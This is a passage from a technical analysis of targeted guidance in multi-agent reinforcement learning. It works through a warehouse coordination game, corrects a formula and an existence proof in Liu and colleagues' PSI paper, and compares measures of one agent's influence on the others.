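Here P(U_tot = u* | σ) is the chance of reaching the target if the agents play σ, and P(σ) is the prior probability that they play it. Liu and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum, which allows for infinitely many equilibria.

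In the warehouse game, let the total utility be the sum of the two companies' payoffs, with no secondary goal. The best total is 18, which the companies reach only if both optimise space. The example is slightly simpler than Liu and colleagues' setting, since the equilibria already differ in task utility. With a prior of 1/3 on each equilibrium, the calculation is:

| Equilibrium | Prior | Chance of a total of 18 | Product |
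|---|---|---|---|
| Both optimise space | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Both randomise | 1/3 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.053 |
| Both prioritise speed | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 1 | | **0.387** |

Suppose an intervention forces company A to optimise space, and company B knows this before it chooses. B's best response is to optimise space too, so the total is 18 with probability 1. The effect is 1 − 0.387, or about 0.613.

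Most of this effect depends on B's response. If A optimised space but B kept its old policy, the chance of a total of 18 would be 1, 0.4 or 0, depending on the equilibrium, with an average of about 0.467. The effect would then be only 0.08. The other 0.533 comes from B adapting its policy.

The effect also depends heavily on the prior over equilibria. Policy gradient from random starting points converges to the better equilibrium 68% of the time, to the worse one 32% of the time, and almost never to the one in which both companies randomise. With these frequencies as the prior, the probability of a total of 18 without the intervention is 0.68, and the effect of the same intervention is 0.32, about half as large as before.

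The measure counts only exact hits, so all misses count the same, whether the total is 9 from mismatched choices or 10 from both companies choosing speed. An average would distinguish these totals. With equal priors, the expected total rises from 12.93 to 18. If the total utility can take a continuous range of values, the probability of hitting one value exactly may be zero under every policy. For long games, Liu and colleagues replace the one-off utility with the sum of team utilities over time when they train the guidance function.

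### An error in the printed formula

The calculation above uses a probability of 1 for the world with the intervention. The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, gives a different value if one takes it literally. They assume that the intervention reduces the set of possible equilibria to a smaller set that still contains the preferred one, and write the effect as

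Σ P(u* | σ) P(σ) over the remaining equilibria − Σ P(u* | σ) P(σ) over all equilibria

where P(u* | σ) is short for P(U_tot = u* | σ). Both sums use the same probabilities P(σ). Every term in the first sum also appears in the second, so the remaining equilibria cancel out and the result is

−Σ P(u* | σ) P(σ) over the equilibria that the intervention removes

No term in this sum is negative, so the effect can never be positive. In the warehouse game, the intervention guarantees the best outcome, because it leaves only the equilibrium in which both companies optimise space. But the first sum is 1/3 × 1 = 0.333, so the effect is 0.333 − 0.387, or about −0.053, and the intervention appears slightly harmful.

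The mistake is that the probabilities of the remaining equilibria no longer add up to 1. The simplest correction is to renormalise them by dividing the first sum by their total prior probability. For the successful intervention, this gives 0.333 ÷ 0.333 = 1, and the effect is 0.613 again. The table compares the two versions for several interventions.

| Equilibria that remain | Effect as printed | Effect after renormalising |
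|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Both optimise space; both randomise | 0 | 0.193 |
| Both optimise space | −0.053 | 0.613 |
| Both prioritise speed | −0.387 | −0.387 |

An algorithm that maximised the printed version would not rank any intervention above doing nothing, and it would rank the best intervention below one that leaves the companies sometimes randomising.

Liu and colleagues probably intended a new distribution in the first sum, since their text describes the intervention as inducing a probability distribution over the smaller set. Their second formula, which they use as the basis for training, makes this explicit:

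P(U_tot = u* | do(σ_pre)) = Σ P(U_tot = u* | σ) P(σ | do(σ_pre))

Here σ_pre is the value the intervention gives the new parent. The probability of each policy profile is now conditional on the intervention, so the probabilities add up to 1 in both worlds. If the intervention makes it certain that both companies optimise space, that profile has probability 1 and the effect is positive, as it should be.

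The second formula is also more general than renormalising. Dividing by the remaining probability assumes that the intervention leaves the relative odds of the remaining equilibria unchanged, which may not be true. When company A receives a bonus of 1 for optimising space, all three equilibria remain, so renormalising gives an effect of 0. But under policy gradient from random starting points, the probability that both companies optimise space rises from 0.68 to 0.82, so the second formula gives an effect of 0.14.

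However, the formula does not determine P(σ | do(σ_pre)), so an analyst needs a model of how agents select an equilibrium, both with and without the intervention. With learning agents, the analyst can instead train the team many times under each condition and compare how often it reaches the target. This estimates the effect of the guidance for that training algorithm, and the effect could differ for another algorithm.

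### Selecting an equilibrium or committing an agent

Guidance can improve an outcome either by helping the agents reach an existing equilibrium or by committing one agent to a policy it would not choose in any equilibrium.

The warehouse intervention selects an existing equilibrium. Once both companies optimise space, neither gains by switching, so the operator needs to guide A only until B has responded.

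The job market lottery is a commitment because its policy is not part of any equilibrium of the original game. If the authorities abolished the lottery, the firm would still hire everyone at first, and workers would stop going to university.

Another example is Mishra and colleagues' game, where the leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by openly committing to bottom. The better outcome lasts only as long as the commitment, because the leader would get 4 by switching back to top while the follower still played right.

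Liu and colleagues' first formula cannot measure the effect of a commitment, even when renormalised. It averages over a subset of the original equilibria, and the leader's game has only one equilibrium, in which the leader never gets a payoff of 3. The formula therefore gives an effect of 0 on the probability of getting 3, although the commitment raises that probability from 0 to 1. The second formula can represent this change because it can assign probability to any policy profile, not just the original equilibria.

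The distinction also matters when an operator interprets an experiment. If a team reaches its target with high probability while guidance is active, the agents may have settled on a better equilibrium, or the guidance may be holding one agent to a policy that it would otherwise abandon. To find out which, the operator could remove the guidance, let all the agents continue to learn, and see whether the behaviour lasts.

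### Whether a best intervention exists

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some pre-strategy intervention maximises the effect. Let x be an intervention and f(x) the probability of reaching the target under it. They assume that the set of possible interventions is compact. If each intervention is a finite list of numbers, this means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary. They also assume that f is upper semicontinuous, meaning that if a sequence of interventions approaches x, the limit of their success probabilities cannot be higher than f(x). The function may jump, but at the jump it must take the higher value.

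The proof then has four steps:

1. The probability of reaching the target without the intervention does not depend on x, so maximising the effect is the same as maximising f.
2. Since f is a probability, it has a least upper bound γ, which is at most 1.
3. Some sequence of interventions has success probabilities that approach γ. Because the set is compact, part of this sequence converges to an intervention x̄ in the set.
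4. By upper semicontinuity, f(x̄) is at least γ. It cannot be more than γ, so x̄ achieves the maximum.

Doing nothing is one of the options and has an effect of 0, so the best effect is never negative, but it may be 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second prisoner confesses whatever the first one does. No policy for the first prisoner can make both stay silent, so if that is the target outcome, every intervention on that policy has an effect of 0. The proposition therefore does not guarantee that guiding one agent will achieve anything.

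The continuity assumption is harder to justify. The chance of reaching the target would change smoothly with the targeted agent's probabilities if the other agents' policies stayed fixed, but the other agents respond, and a best response can change abruptly. Suppose an intervention makes company A optimise space with probability a, and B knows a. B's response switches from speed to space at a = 0.4, where B is indifferent. Let t be the probability that B chooses space when a = 0.4.

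| A's probability of space | B's response | Chance that both optimise space | Chance that only B optimises space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | speed | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 0.4 | space with probability t | 0.4t | 0.6t |
| Above 0.4 | space | a | 1 − a |

If the operator wants both companies to optimise space, the best choice is a = 1, which reaches the target for certain whatever the value of t. A maximum exists here even when f is not upper semicontinuous, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

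The result changes if the operator wants A to choose speed while B chooses space, which gives A a utility of 6 and B a utility of 3. The operator wants a to be as low as possible, but B stops choosing space if a falls below 0.4. The probability of success is 0.59 at a = 0.41 and 0.599 at a = 0.401, and approaches 0.6 as a approaches 0.4. At a = 0.4, B is indifferent, and the probability reaches 0.6 only if B always chooses space. If B ever chooses speed at that point, f is not upper semicontinuous and no best intervention exists, because the operator can always do slightly better by moving a closer to 0.4. The same holds if the target is a total utility of 9, which the companies get from either mismatch.

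The leader's best commitment in Mishra and colleagues' game also depends on a favourable tie-break. In both games, the maximum exists if the indifferent agent does what the operator wants. An operator who judges each intervention by its worst equilibrium, as Wang's planner does, cannot assume the agent will do so.

Liu and colleagues use rock, paper, scissors to defend their assumption that f is upper semicontinuous. They note that if one player chooses rock slightly less than a third of the time, the probability that the opponent plays paper jumps to 0. This shows that f need not be continuous, but not that it is upper semicontinuous. If the player instead chooses rock slightly more than a third of the time, and the other two equally often, the opponent's best response is to play paper every time. The probability of paper stays at 1 as the player's policy approaches equal probabilities from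 that side, but it is 1/3 in the equilibrium. For an operator who wants the opponent to play paper, f is therefore lower at the equilibrium than its limit from that side, which violates the assumption.

The failure matters little in theory, because the operator can always get as close to the upper bound as desired. In practice, however, B's incentive becomes very weak near a tie. B's gain from choosing space over speed is 5a − 2, which is 3 when a = 1 but only 0.05 when a = 0.41. An agent that learns from noisy rewards could easily miss a difference that small. Guidance towards the mismatched outcome works best where B has almost no reason to cooperate, whereas B has a clear reason to follow guidance towards both companies optimising space.

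## Other measures of one agent's influence on the others

The effect of guidance defined above is the effect of changing one agent's policy when the other agents can change theirs in response. Most other measures of influence in multi-agent reinforcement learning concern a single action. The analyst keeps every policy fixed and works out what would have been different if one agent had taken another action at one moment.

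Two versions of the warehouse game help to compare these measures. In the simultaneous version, company B never sees company A's choice. In the sequential version, A chooses first, and B sees the choice and matches it, which is B's best response whatever A chooses. The team's total is again 18 if both companies optimise space, 10 if both prioritise speed, and 9 if their choices differ.

### Influence on another agent's actions

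Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing what other agents do. The influence of agent k on agent j at one step is

influence = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

where a_k and a_j are the two agents' actions and s_j is what j observes of the environment. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 if they are the same. The left-hand distribution gives j's probabilities after k's actual action. The right-hand one averages j's probabilities over all the actions k might have taken. Agent k's reward is then a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and its influence on every other agent.

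In the sequential warehouse game, suppose A chooses space or speed with equal probability. Before A moves, each of B's two possible actions has probability 1/2. After A moves, B's action is certain, so A's influence is 1 bit. In the simultaneous game, A's influence is 0 because B's probabilities are the same whatever A does.

Jaques and colleagues prove that the average influence equals the mutual information between the two actions, which is how much one reveals about the other. A's average influence is therefore low when its choice is predictable. If A chooses space 90% of the time, choosing space has 0.15 bits of influence and choosing speed has 3.32, for an average of 0.47. If A always chooses space, its influence is 0, even though B follows it and they reach the best outcome. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the influence is useful. If B always did the opposite of A, A's influence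 would still be 1 bit, but the total would be only 9. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way.

The experiments used two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In *Cleanup*, agents also clean a river, and in *Harvest*, they share a limited supply of apples. Teams with the influence reward collected more than ordinary learners, and more than a control group that could see one another's actions but received no reward for influence. One influencer in *Cleanup* learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples outside the neighbour's field of view.

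The basic method needs access to the other agents' policies, and the influencer has to act first. In a later version, each agent learns to predict the others from their past behaviour and estimates its influence on their next actions, so agents can train independently and influence one another.

Jaques and colleagues also applied the reward to messages instead of physical actions. Listeners learned only from their own ordinary reward, so they had no reason to heed a message that didn't help them. Across 100 training conditions, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Because the agents met repeatedly, a speaker that misled others would have lost its influence, which might not happen in a single encounter.

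### Credit for an action within a team reward

When a team shares one reward, an agent cannot easily tell whether its own action helped. A difference reward compares the team's reward r with what it would have been if agent i had taken some default action c while the others acted as they did:

D_i = r(s, u) − r(s, (u_−i, c))

Here s is the state, u is the joint action and u_−i is the other agents' joint action. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any action that raises D_i also raises the team's reward.

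The idea comes from work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines an agent's "wonderful life utility" as the difference between the actual outcome and one in which the agent's contribution is set to a fixed value, as if the agent had never existed. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) describes a version in which the analyst resets everything the agent affects and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. This removes the other agents' responses without calculating what they would have done instead.

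Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid having to choose a default action. Their method, COMA, compares the action taken with the average over the agent's own policy:

A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′_i | τ_i) Q(s, (u_−i, u′_i))

where Q is the expected total future reward, τ_i is what agent i has observed and done so far, and the sum runs over its possible actions u′_i. A central critic learns Q during training, so the method needs no extra simulations. The others' current actions stay fixed, but Q includes their later reactions under their existing policies.

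Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit could see only its immediate surroundings. On average, COMA performed significantly better than other methods that trained agents with critics, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that had access to the full state of the game.

If speed is A's default action in the simultaneous warehouse game, A's difference reward for choosing space is 18 − 9 = 9 when B chooses space and 9 − 10 = −1 when B chooses speed. Once both companies have settled on speed, the difference reward therefore penalizes A for switching, even though the total would rise from 10 to 18 if B switched too. COMA has the same problem, since the advantage of space for A is 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 if A still chooses at random while B always chooses speed.

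### Effects on the surroundings

In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that developed PSI, measure an agent's effect on its surroundings. They wanted to help teams learn when rewards are rare, for instance when only winning is rewarded. In such settings, some agents may learn to do very little.

Their method, LAIES, divides the state into an internal part, which describes the agents themselves, and an external part. In a warehouse, the robots' positions might be internal and the arrangement of the stock external. A learned model predicts the next external state for each action an agent could take, given what the others are doing. In its practical form, the agent's effect is

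effect = (external state after the actual action − mean external state after the alternatives)²

An agent is "fully lazy" if its actions have no effect on the external state. LAIES rewards each agent for its own effect on that state and the team for the effect of its joint action. Liu, Pu and colleagues report that it did better than earlier methods on versions of StarCraft and a football simulator in which rewards are rare.

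The measure rewards change in any direction. If an agent has only two actions, each is the sole alternative to the other, so both get the same score. In the warehouse, LAIES would therefore encourage A to do something with the stock but would not favour space over speed. Liu, Pu and colleagues also list as limitations that the method requires internal and external states to be separable and that its definition of laziness misses some ways an agent can be lazy.

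Other researchers apply the same idea to teammates. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds up the influence of an agent's action on each teammate's next state and gives the agent a reward for it:

r_total = r_team + α Σ CI(i, j), summed over the teammates j

Here CI(i, j) is the influence of agent i's action on agent j's next state, and α is its weight. *MAGIC* (2026) extends the measurement over several future steps. To address harmful influence, it also estimates whether the action was good for the task and uses that estimate to decide how much of the influence to reward. This makes the signal more useful for training, but the underlying measure still concerns one agent's current action.

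### Effects that pass through other agents

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies how much of an action's effect comes from other agents' reactions. In one simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. If the patient dies, a different recommendation might have saved them because it was a better treatment, or because it would have led the clinician to override it.

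To separate these explanations, they compare three worlds:

- In the reference world, the AI makes its original recommendation.
- In the alternative world, it makes a different one, and everyone reacts under their existing policies.
- In the mixed world, the AI makes its original recommendation, but the clinician acts as in the alternative world. The AI's later actions are those of the reference world.

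The clinician-specific effect is the probability of a good outcome in the mixed world minus its probability in the reference world. The same definition works for any group of agents whose reactions the analyst wants to isolate.

Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at simulated failures and selected alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The clinician-specific effect exceeded 0.75 for close to 40% of the selected AI actions, even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high. For those actions, crediting the whole improvement to the AI's choice of treatment would have been misleading.

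Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total effect of an action into a part that passes through all later actions and a part that passes through the environment:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through states

The reverse effect starts from the alternative world and undoes the action's influence on the environment while keeping everyone's new reactions.

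The sequential warehouse game shows why the formula takes this form. Suppose A chose speed and B matched it, for a total of 10. If A had chosen space, B would have matched that too, for a total of 18, so the total effect is 8. Changing only B's reaction gives 9, so the effect through agents is −1. Starting from 18 and undoing only A's action also gives 9, so the reverse effect is −9. The formula gives −1 − (−9) = 8. Adding the effects of changing each company's action alone would give −1 + (−1) = −2, because the total rises only when both actions change.

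In one of the sepsis cases, a different decision by the clinician would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. Of this effect, 45.6% came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the direct change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part using the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could start to react. They suggest assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame, instead of all of it, if the clinician could not have predicted the AI's reactions.

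### Empowerment and the choice of whom to guide

Liu and colleagues, who developed PSI, always guide an agent chosen in advance. They suggest that empowerment could help to choose the agent, but leave this for future work. Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect the future, whatever it currently does:

empowerment = max I(Y_t; U_0, …, U_t−1 | x₀)

I is the mutual information between a sequence U of the agent's actions and a later observation Y_t, given that the agent starts in state x₀. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

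Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend this to several agents by treating the others' actions as interference. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional actions and observations, their approximation becomes

empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + f²P / (σ² + g²P′))

where P and P′ limit the size of the agent's and the other agent's actions, f and g are the effects of those actions on the observation, and σ² is sensor noise. With f²P = 3 and σ² = 1, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment if it is alone. If the other agent adds interference of g²P′ = 2, this falls to half a bit.

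Shah and colleagues had agents maximise either their own empowerment or another agent's. When each maximised its own, two mechanically linked agents cooperated if about equally strong; otherwise, one came to dominate. A simulated flock split into two groups moving in opposite directions. More empowerment for each agent therefore does not guarantee better coordination.

To choose whom to guide, an operator would need to measure a candidate's power over its teammates rather than over its own future. Shah and colleagues mention this possibility but do not develop it. In the sequential warehouse game, A has 1 bit of power over B's action, and B has none over A's. An operator using this measure would correctly choose A, even if A currently always chooses space, because the measure depends on what A could do. In the simultaneous game, neither company has any power over the other's action, so the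 measure gives no reason to guide either.

### The effect of an action and the effect of a policy

The table shows what happens when both companies start by prioritising speed and A switches to optimising space. For social influence, A instead chooses at random.

| Measure | Simultaneous game | Sequential game |
|---|---|---|
| A's social influence on B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A's difference reward for space, with speed as the default | −1 | 9 |
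| Effect on the total through B's reaction alone | 0 | −1 |
| Total effect of A's action, with policies fixed | −1 | +8 |
| Effect of committing A to space, if B knows and adapts | +8 | +8 |

In the simultaneous game, A's action has no effect on B's action, yet committing A to space before B chooses raises the total from 10 to 18. B can respond to A's policy without seeing A's action, as long as it knows the policy. An operator who relied on social influence as a measure would wrongly conclude that guiding A could not change B's behaviour.

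The difference follows from the games' relevance graphs. B's best rule depends on A's in the simultaneous game, but in the sequential game it is to match A's action whatever policy A follows. B's action then changes with A's while its rule stays the same. A's action can therefore influence B's action without A's rule being relevant to B's, and the reverse is also possible.

Repeated play narrows the gap, because if B can see A's previous choices and reacts to them, a measure of influence on later actions will detect this. But the measure will not predict how B's policy will change as B learns from a long series of rewards.

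The measures therefore answer different questions and need different information:

| Measure | Question | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | How much does an action change others' actions under their current policies? | The others' policies or a learned model of their behaviour |
| Difference reward and COMA | How much did an action add to the team's reward, given what others did at that moment? | A simulator and a default action, or a learned central critic |
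| LAIES | How much does an action change the external state, given the others' actions? | A division of the state and a learned model of its external part |
| Agent-specific effect | How much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through certain agents' reactions? | A causal model and assumptions about hidden randomness |
| Empowerment | How much could an agent's actions affect a chosen part of the future? | A model of how the state changes |
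| Policy-level effect | How does the outcome change if one policy changes and others can adapt? | A model of how agents choose policies, or repeated training |

### Estimating effects from recorded behaviour

Without a simulator, an analyst may have only records of what the agents did. Agent-specific effects are especially hard to estimate from such records because they combine events from worlds that cannot all occur. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the records generally do not determine even the average effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

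They solve this by assuming "noise monotonicity", which means that each variable depends on its causes and a hidden random number, and that a higher number never moves the variable down a fixed ordering of its values. The analyst can then infer which random numbers fit the recorded events, replay those events with a different action, and average the results. Every observed pattern of behaviour fits some model of this kind, so the analyst cannot use the records to disprove the assumption. In a test with known correct answers, using the wrong ordering could cause large errors.

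Hidden intentions create another problem. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, instead of when the traffic light turns green. They estimate the effect of agent i's action on the next state with

P(s_t+1 | do(a_i), H) = Σ P(s_t+1 | a_i, a_−i, H) P(a_−i | H)

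where H is the recorded history and the sum runs over the other agents' possible actions a_−i. The analyst does not need to know anyone's intentions if they affect the next state only through the agents' actions.

The records must also contain enough variety. If both warehouse companies have always chosen speed, no formula can recover what would happen if they chose space. Ghosh and colleagues replace a share of the agents' actions with random ones while collecting data. In three coordination tasks with two to four agents, more randomness led to more accurate models. When the agents later behaved adversarially, the added randomness reduced the models' error by up to two orders of magnitude.

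The formula takes the other agents' policies, P(a_−i | H), as given. An analyst can use it to predict what would happen if B followed a new policy, but not which policy B would adopt after learning that A had changed. To estimate the policy-level effect, the analyst could retrain B using the recovered model as a simulator.

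## Learning the intervention with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues learn an intervention by trial and error instead of finding it by solving a game. They train the guidance function, the targeted agent and its teammates together in games that last many steps. Because their theory concerns influence diagrams, they first have to express such a game as a MAID. They then argue that what the diagram shows about solving a game also applies to learning to play one.

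### A Markov game as an influence diagram

Markov games are a standard model of several agents acting over time. At each step, every agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and the actions together determine a reward and the next state. In a team-reward Markov game, all agents receive the same reward R. The team looks for the joint policy π that maximises the expected total over an episode:

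max E_π[ Σ R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over the steps t

Here s_t is the state and a_t the joint action. To turn this into a MAID, the modeller makes a separate copy of each variable for each step and matches the parts as follows:

| Markov game | MAID |
|---|---|
| State at step t | Chance variable S_t |
| Agent i's action at step t | Decision variable of agent i, with S_t as its parent |
| Transition function | Distribution of S_t+1, given S_t and all decisions at step t |
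| Reward at step t | Utility variable, with S_t and all decisions at step t as parents |
| Agent i's policy | Agent i's decision rules |
| Expected total reward | Expected utility |

A utility variable belongs to one agent, so a shared reward needs one copy per agent. A game with three agents and 25 steps becomes a diagram of 175 variables: 25 states, 75 decisions and 75 utility variables.

Liu and colleagues' setting closely matches a MAID, but they give each agent a stationary policy, which prescribes the same behaviour whenever the same state occurs, whereas a MAID has a separate rule for every decision. Suppose tidying the stock takes a little effort now and saves effort later. Tidying at the last step is a waste, but an agent with a stationary policy cannot stop tidying only at that step unless the state includes the time.

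If every agent sees the state, an analyst can solve the unrolled diagram backwards from the last step, treating the decisions at each step as one group. In the relevance graph, decisions at the same step depend on each other, because they all affect the shared reward and no agent sees the others' choices. Each decision also depends on the decision rules at later steps, which determine how much the next state is worth, but not on earlier rules, because knowing the current state blocks every path from them to future rewards. An agent's own decisions never form a cycle, so the agents have sufficient recall even if they remember only the current state, and at least one equilibrium exists.

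This order no longer works when agents see only part of the state, as in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. An earlier action is then a clue to something hidden, as a degree is in the job market, and an agent must know the rule that produced the action to interpret it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that such an agent needs beliefs about what the others have observed as well as about the state, and that in general no finite summary of the past is enough.

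### Optimal policies and inferior equilibria

Liu and colleagues state that maximising the team's objective is equivalent to reaching a Nash equilibrium, but the implication holds in only one direction. An optimal joint policy is an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by deviating would raise the whole team's reward, which is already at its maximum. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) calls this immediate and adds that an equilibrium need not be optimal.

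Garrido-Merchán proves that the converse fails with a two-action game. The team gets K if both agents choose action 1, nothing if both choose action 0, and −P if they differ, where K and P are positive. If both choose 0, an agent that switches alone lowers the team's payoff from 0 to −P, so this is an equilibrium. Its payoff is K below the optimum, and K can be as large as we like. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also states that an inferior equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

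Learning agents would probably avoid the trap in that particular game. Against a partner who acts at random, action 1 earns (K − P)/2 on average and action 0 earns −P/2, so action 1 looks better from the start. A third option can change this. Suppose the two robots that meet in an aisle can keep left, keep right or wait, with these team rewards:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right | B waits |
|---|---|---|---|
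| **A keeps left** | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| **A keeps right** | −100 | 10 | 0 |
| **A waits** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both robots to wait, which gives a reward of 2, although they could get 10. With a partner that acts randomly, keeping to either side gives an average reward of −30 and waiting gives 0.67, so both robots soon learn to wait. The robots have no conflict of interest, but they end up in the worse equilibrium because moving is dangerous until they agree on a side.

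Liu and colleagues rely on the distinction between optimal policies and equilibria when they suggest that unguided Hanabi teams get stuck in inferior equilibria.

### Three ways to arrange guidance

Liu and colleagues compare three arrangements, which differ in the role of the guidance signal Z.

| Arrangement | Role of Z | Relevance graph they report |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organisation (no guidance) | Z is a pattern of behaviour that the agents produce themselves. The other agent's decision affects Z, and Z affects the targeted agent's utility. | cyclic |
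| Global intervention (guidance to all) | An outside coordinator sends Z to every agent. Z usually affects their utilities too. | acyclic |
| Targeted intervention (guidance to one) | Z feeds the guidance function, whose output D_pre is a new parent of one agent's decision. | acyclic |

Liu and colleagues' argument starts from Koller and Milch's method, which can solve decisions one at a time only if the relevance graph has no cycle. They compare solving decisions one at a time to independent learning, and solving a group of mutually dependent decisions together to centralised training. Guidance that removes the cycle should therefore help independent learners most, since they have no other way to deal with it.

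They conclude that guiding one agent has the same benefit as guiding all of them and is more practical. They also consider an extreme case of global guidance in which each agent learns only from the central signal, so no decision depends on any other.

### Checking the graphs

The s-reachability test gives a different result if the agents share a task reward. In the warehouse example, A is the targeted agent, and we assume that both companies' decisions affect the task reward. To test whether A's decision depends on B's rule, we attach the extra parent R to B's decision. The path from R through B's decision to the task reward is open because A has not seen what B chose. A now also sees D_pre, but this does not block the path because D_pre is not on it. A's decision therefore depends on B's rule, and B's decision depends on A's rule for the same reason, so the cycle remains.

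Showing Z to both companies doesn't remove it either. A traffic light tells every driver what to do, yet it is safe to drive on green only if the drivers facing red stop. What matters is which decisions affect which utilities:

| Diagram for simultaneous moves | A depends on B | B depends on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions affect both utilities | yes | yes |
| The same, with a guidance input for A | yes | yes |
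| The same, with a signal that both see | yes | yes |
| B's decision does not affect A's utility | no | yes |
| Each utility depends only on the agent's own decision and Z | no | no |

For the targeted intervention graph to be acyclic, the diagram must therefore have no path from the other agent's decision to the targeted agent's utility. The description of self-organisation suggests that this path runs through Z without guidance and disappears when guidance supplies Z from outside, because the other agent then no longer affects Z. The cycle disappears because this path is missing, not because of the new input D_pre.

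However, the missing path is inconsistent with the rewards that Liu and colleagues use. The targeted agent's utility includes the shared task reward, which in a cooperative task depends on what the teammates do. The paper also allows each agent to receive an equal share of the team reward, but that share still depends on everyone's actions. With either reward, the test gives a cycle at every step where the agents move simultaneously.

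When the agents take turns, the graph can be acyclic even without guidance if B sees everything that matters to its payoff. If A's action is also a clue to something hidden, as in Hanabi, the graph has a cycle, and giving A an extra input doesn't remove it.

Guidance can remove a dependence by changing the size of the payoffs, which the diagram's arrows don't show. When A receives a bonus of more than 2 for optimising space, space is its best choice whatever B does. A's best rule then no longer depends on B's, although the diagram still has a path between them. So Liu and colleagues could be right that guidance makes a particular game easier to solve, but an analyst would have to check the rewards to confirm it.

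### From solving a game to learning one

Even a correct acyclic graph would not guarantee that independent learners succeed. Koller and Milch's procedure requires all the game's probabilities and payoffs, and it keeps each solution fixed while it finds the next. Independent learners know neither the probabilities nor the payoffs, and they all change their policies at the same time.

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes correspondences that a theorem supports from "structural analogies", in which two models look alike but a solution to one may not solve the other. The idea that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem is a structural analogy, because it fails when the other agents are also learning. The step from backward induction to independent learning is also a structural analogy.

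Liu and colleagues first call the link between acyclic relevance graphs and independent learning an analogy, but later write that acyclic graphs can guarantee that independent learners reach an equilibrium. A procedure closer to the theory would train the agents in the order of the relevance graph, updating the targeted agent first and its teammates in the next turn. They mention such a procedure and leave it for future work.

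Conversely, a cycle doesn't always prevent independent learners from reaching an equilibrium. Suppose the members of a team with a shared reward change their actions one at a time, and only when the change improves the reward. Every change raises the shared reward, so the team never returns to an earlier combination of actions. If there are finitely many combinations, the team must stop at one that no member can improve alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. This also works if A receives a secondary reward for its own action, because every improving change then raises the sum of the task reward and the secondary reward.

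Agents that change their policies at the same time can fail to coordinate. For example, if two robots block each other because one keeps left and the other keeps right, both may switch sides and block each other again. Random exploration and small learning steps make such endless switching less likely.

Simulations in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (2024) suggest that individual rewards need not prevent convergence. Travellers choose between parallel roads that are more likely to become unsafe when too many people use them. Each traveller's reward combines a common term with an individual one. After 100,000 learning steps, their policies were close to a Nash equilibrium, and the remaining gap grew with the size of the individual terms and the rate of exploration. Giving one agent a secondary reward similarly adds an individual term to a team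 reward. But the simulations test whether agents reach some equilibrium, while an operator who uses guidance wants a particular one.

According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learners in a team are sure to reach an equilibrium policy if the equilibrium is unique or if the agents coordinate on which one to select. A large enough bonus can make the equilibrium unique. Suppose that in the warehouse game A optimises space with probability p and B does so with probability q. With a bonus of 3, the slope of A's payoff in p is 5q + 1, which is positive whatever B does, so A moves steadily towards space. Once p passes 0.4, the slope of B's payoff in q, 5p − 2, becomes positive too, and B follows. Independent learners succeed here because A has a reason to settle first. This mechanism could explain any success that guided teams of independent learners have in experiments, without the acyclic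 diagram.

The survey also describes an algorithm that guarantees that independent learners reach the team's optimum, with each learner using only the state, its own actions and its rewards. But like the method of Christianos and colleagues, it requires every agent to adopt it.

### How the algorithm works

PSI is an addition to an existing learning algorithm. The operator chooses the targeted agent by hand and writes a function that scores how well this agent is pursuing the secondary goal. At each step, the targeted agent then goes through the following process:

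1. Its ordinary neural network processes what it observes.
2. A graph network processes the same observation. It treats features, such as the positions of agents and landmarks, as nodes and assigns a strength to the connection between each pair. Connected features exchange information, and the network averages the results into a vector.
3. The guidance function, a further small neural network, takes the observation and the secondary reward from the previous step. It outputs another vector, with 16 or 32 numbers in a navigation task and 128 or 256 in Hanabi.
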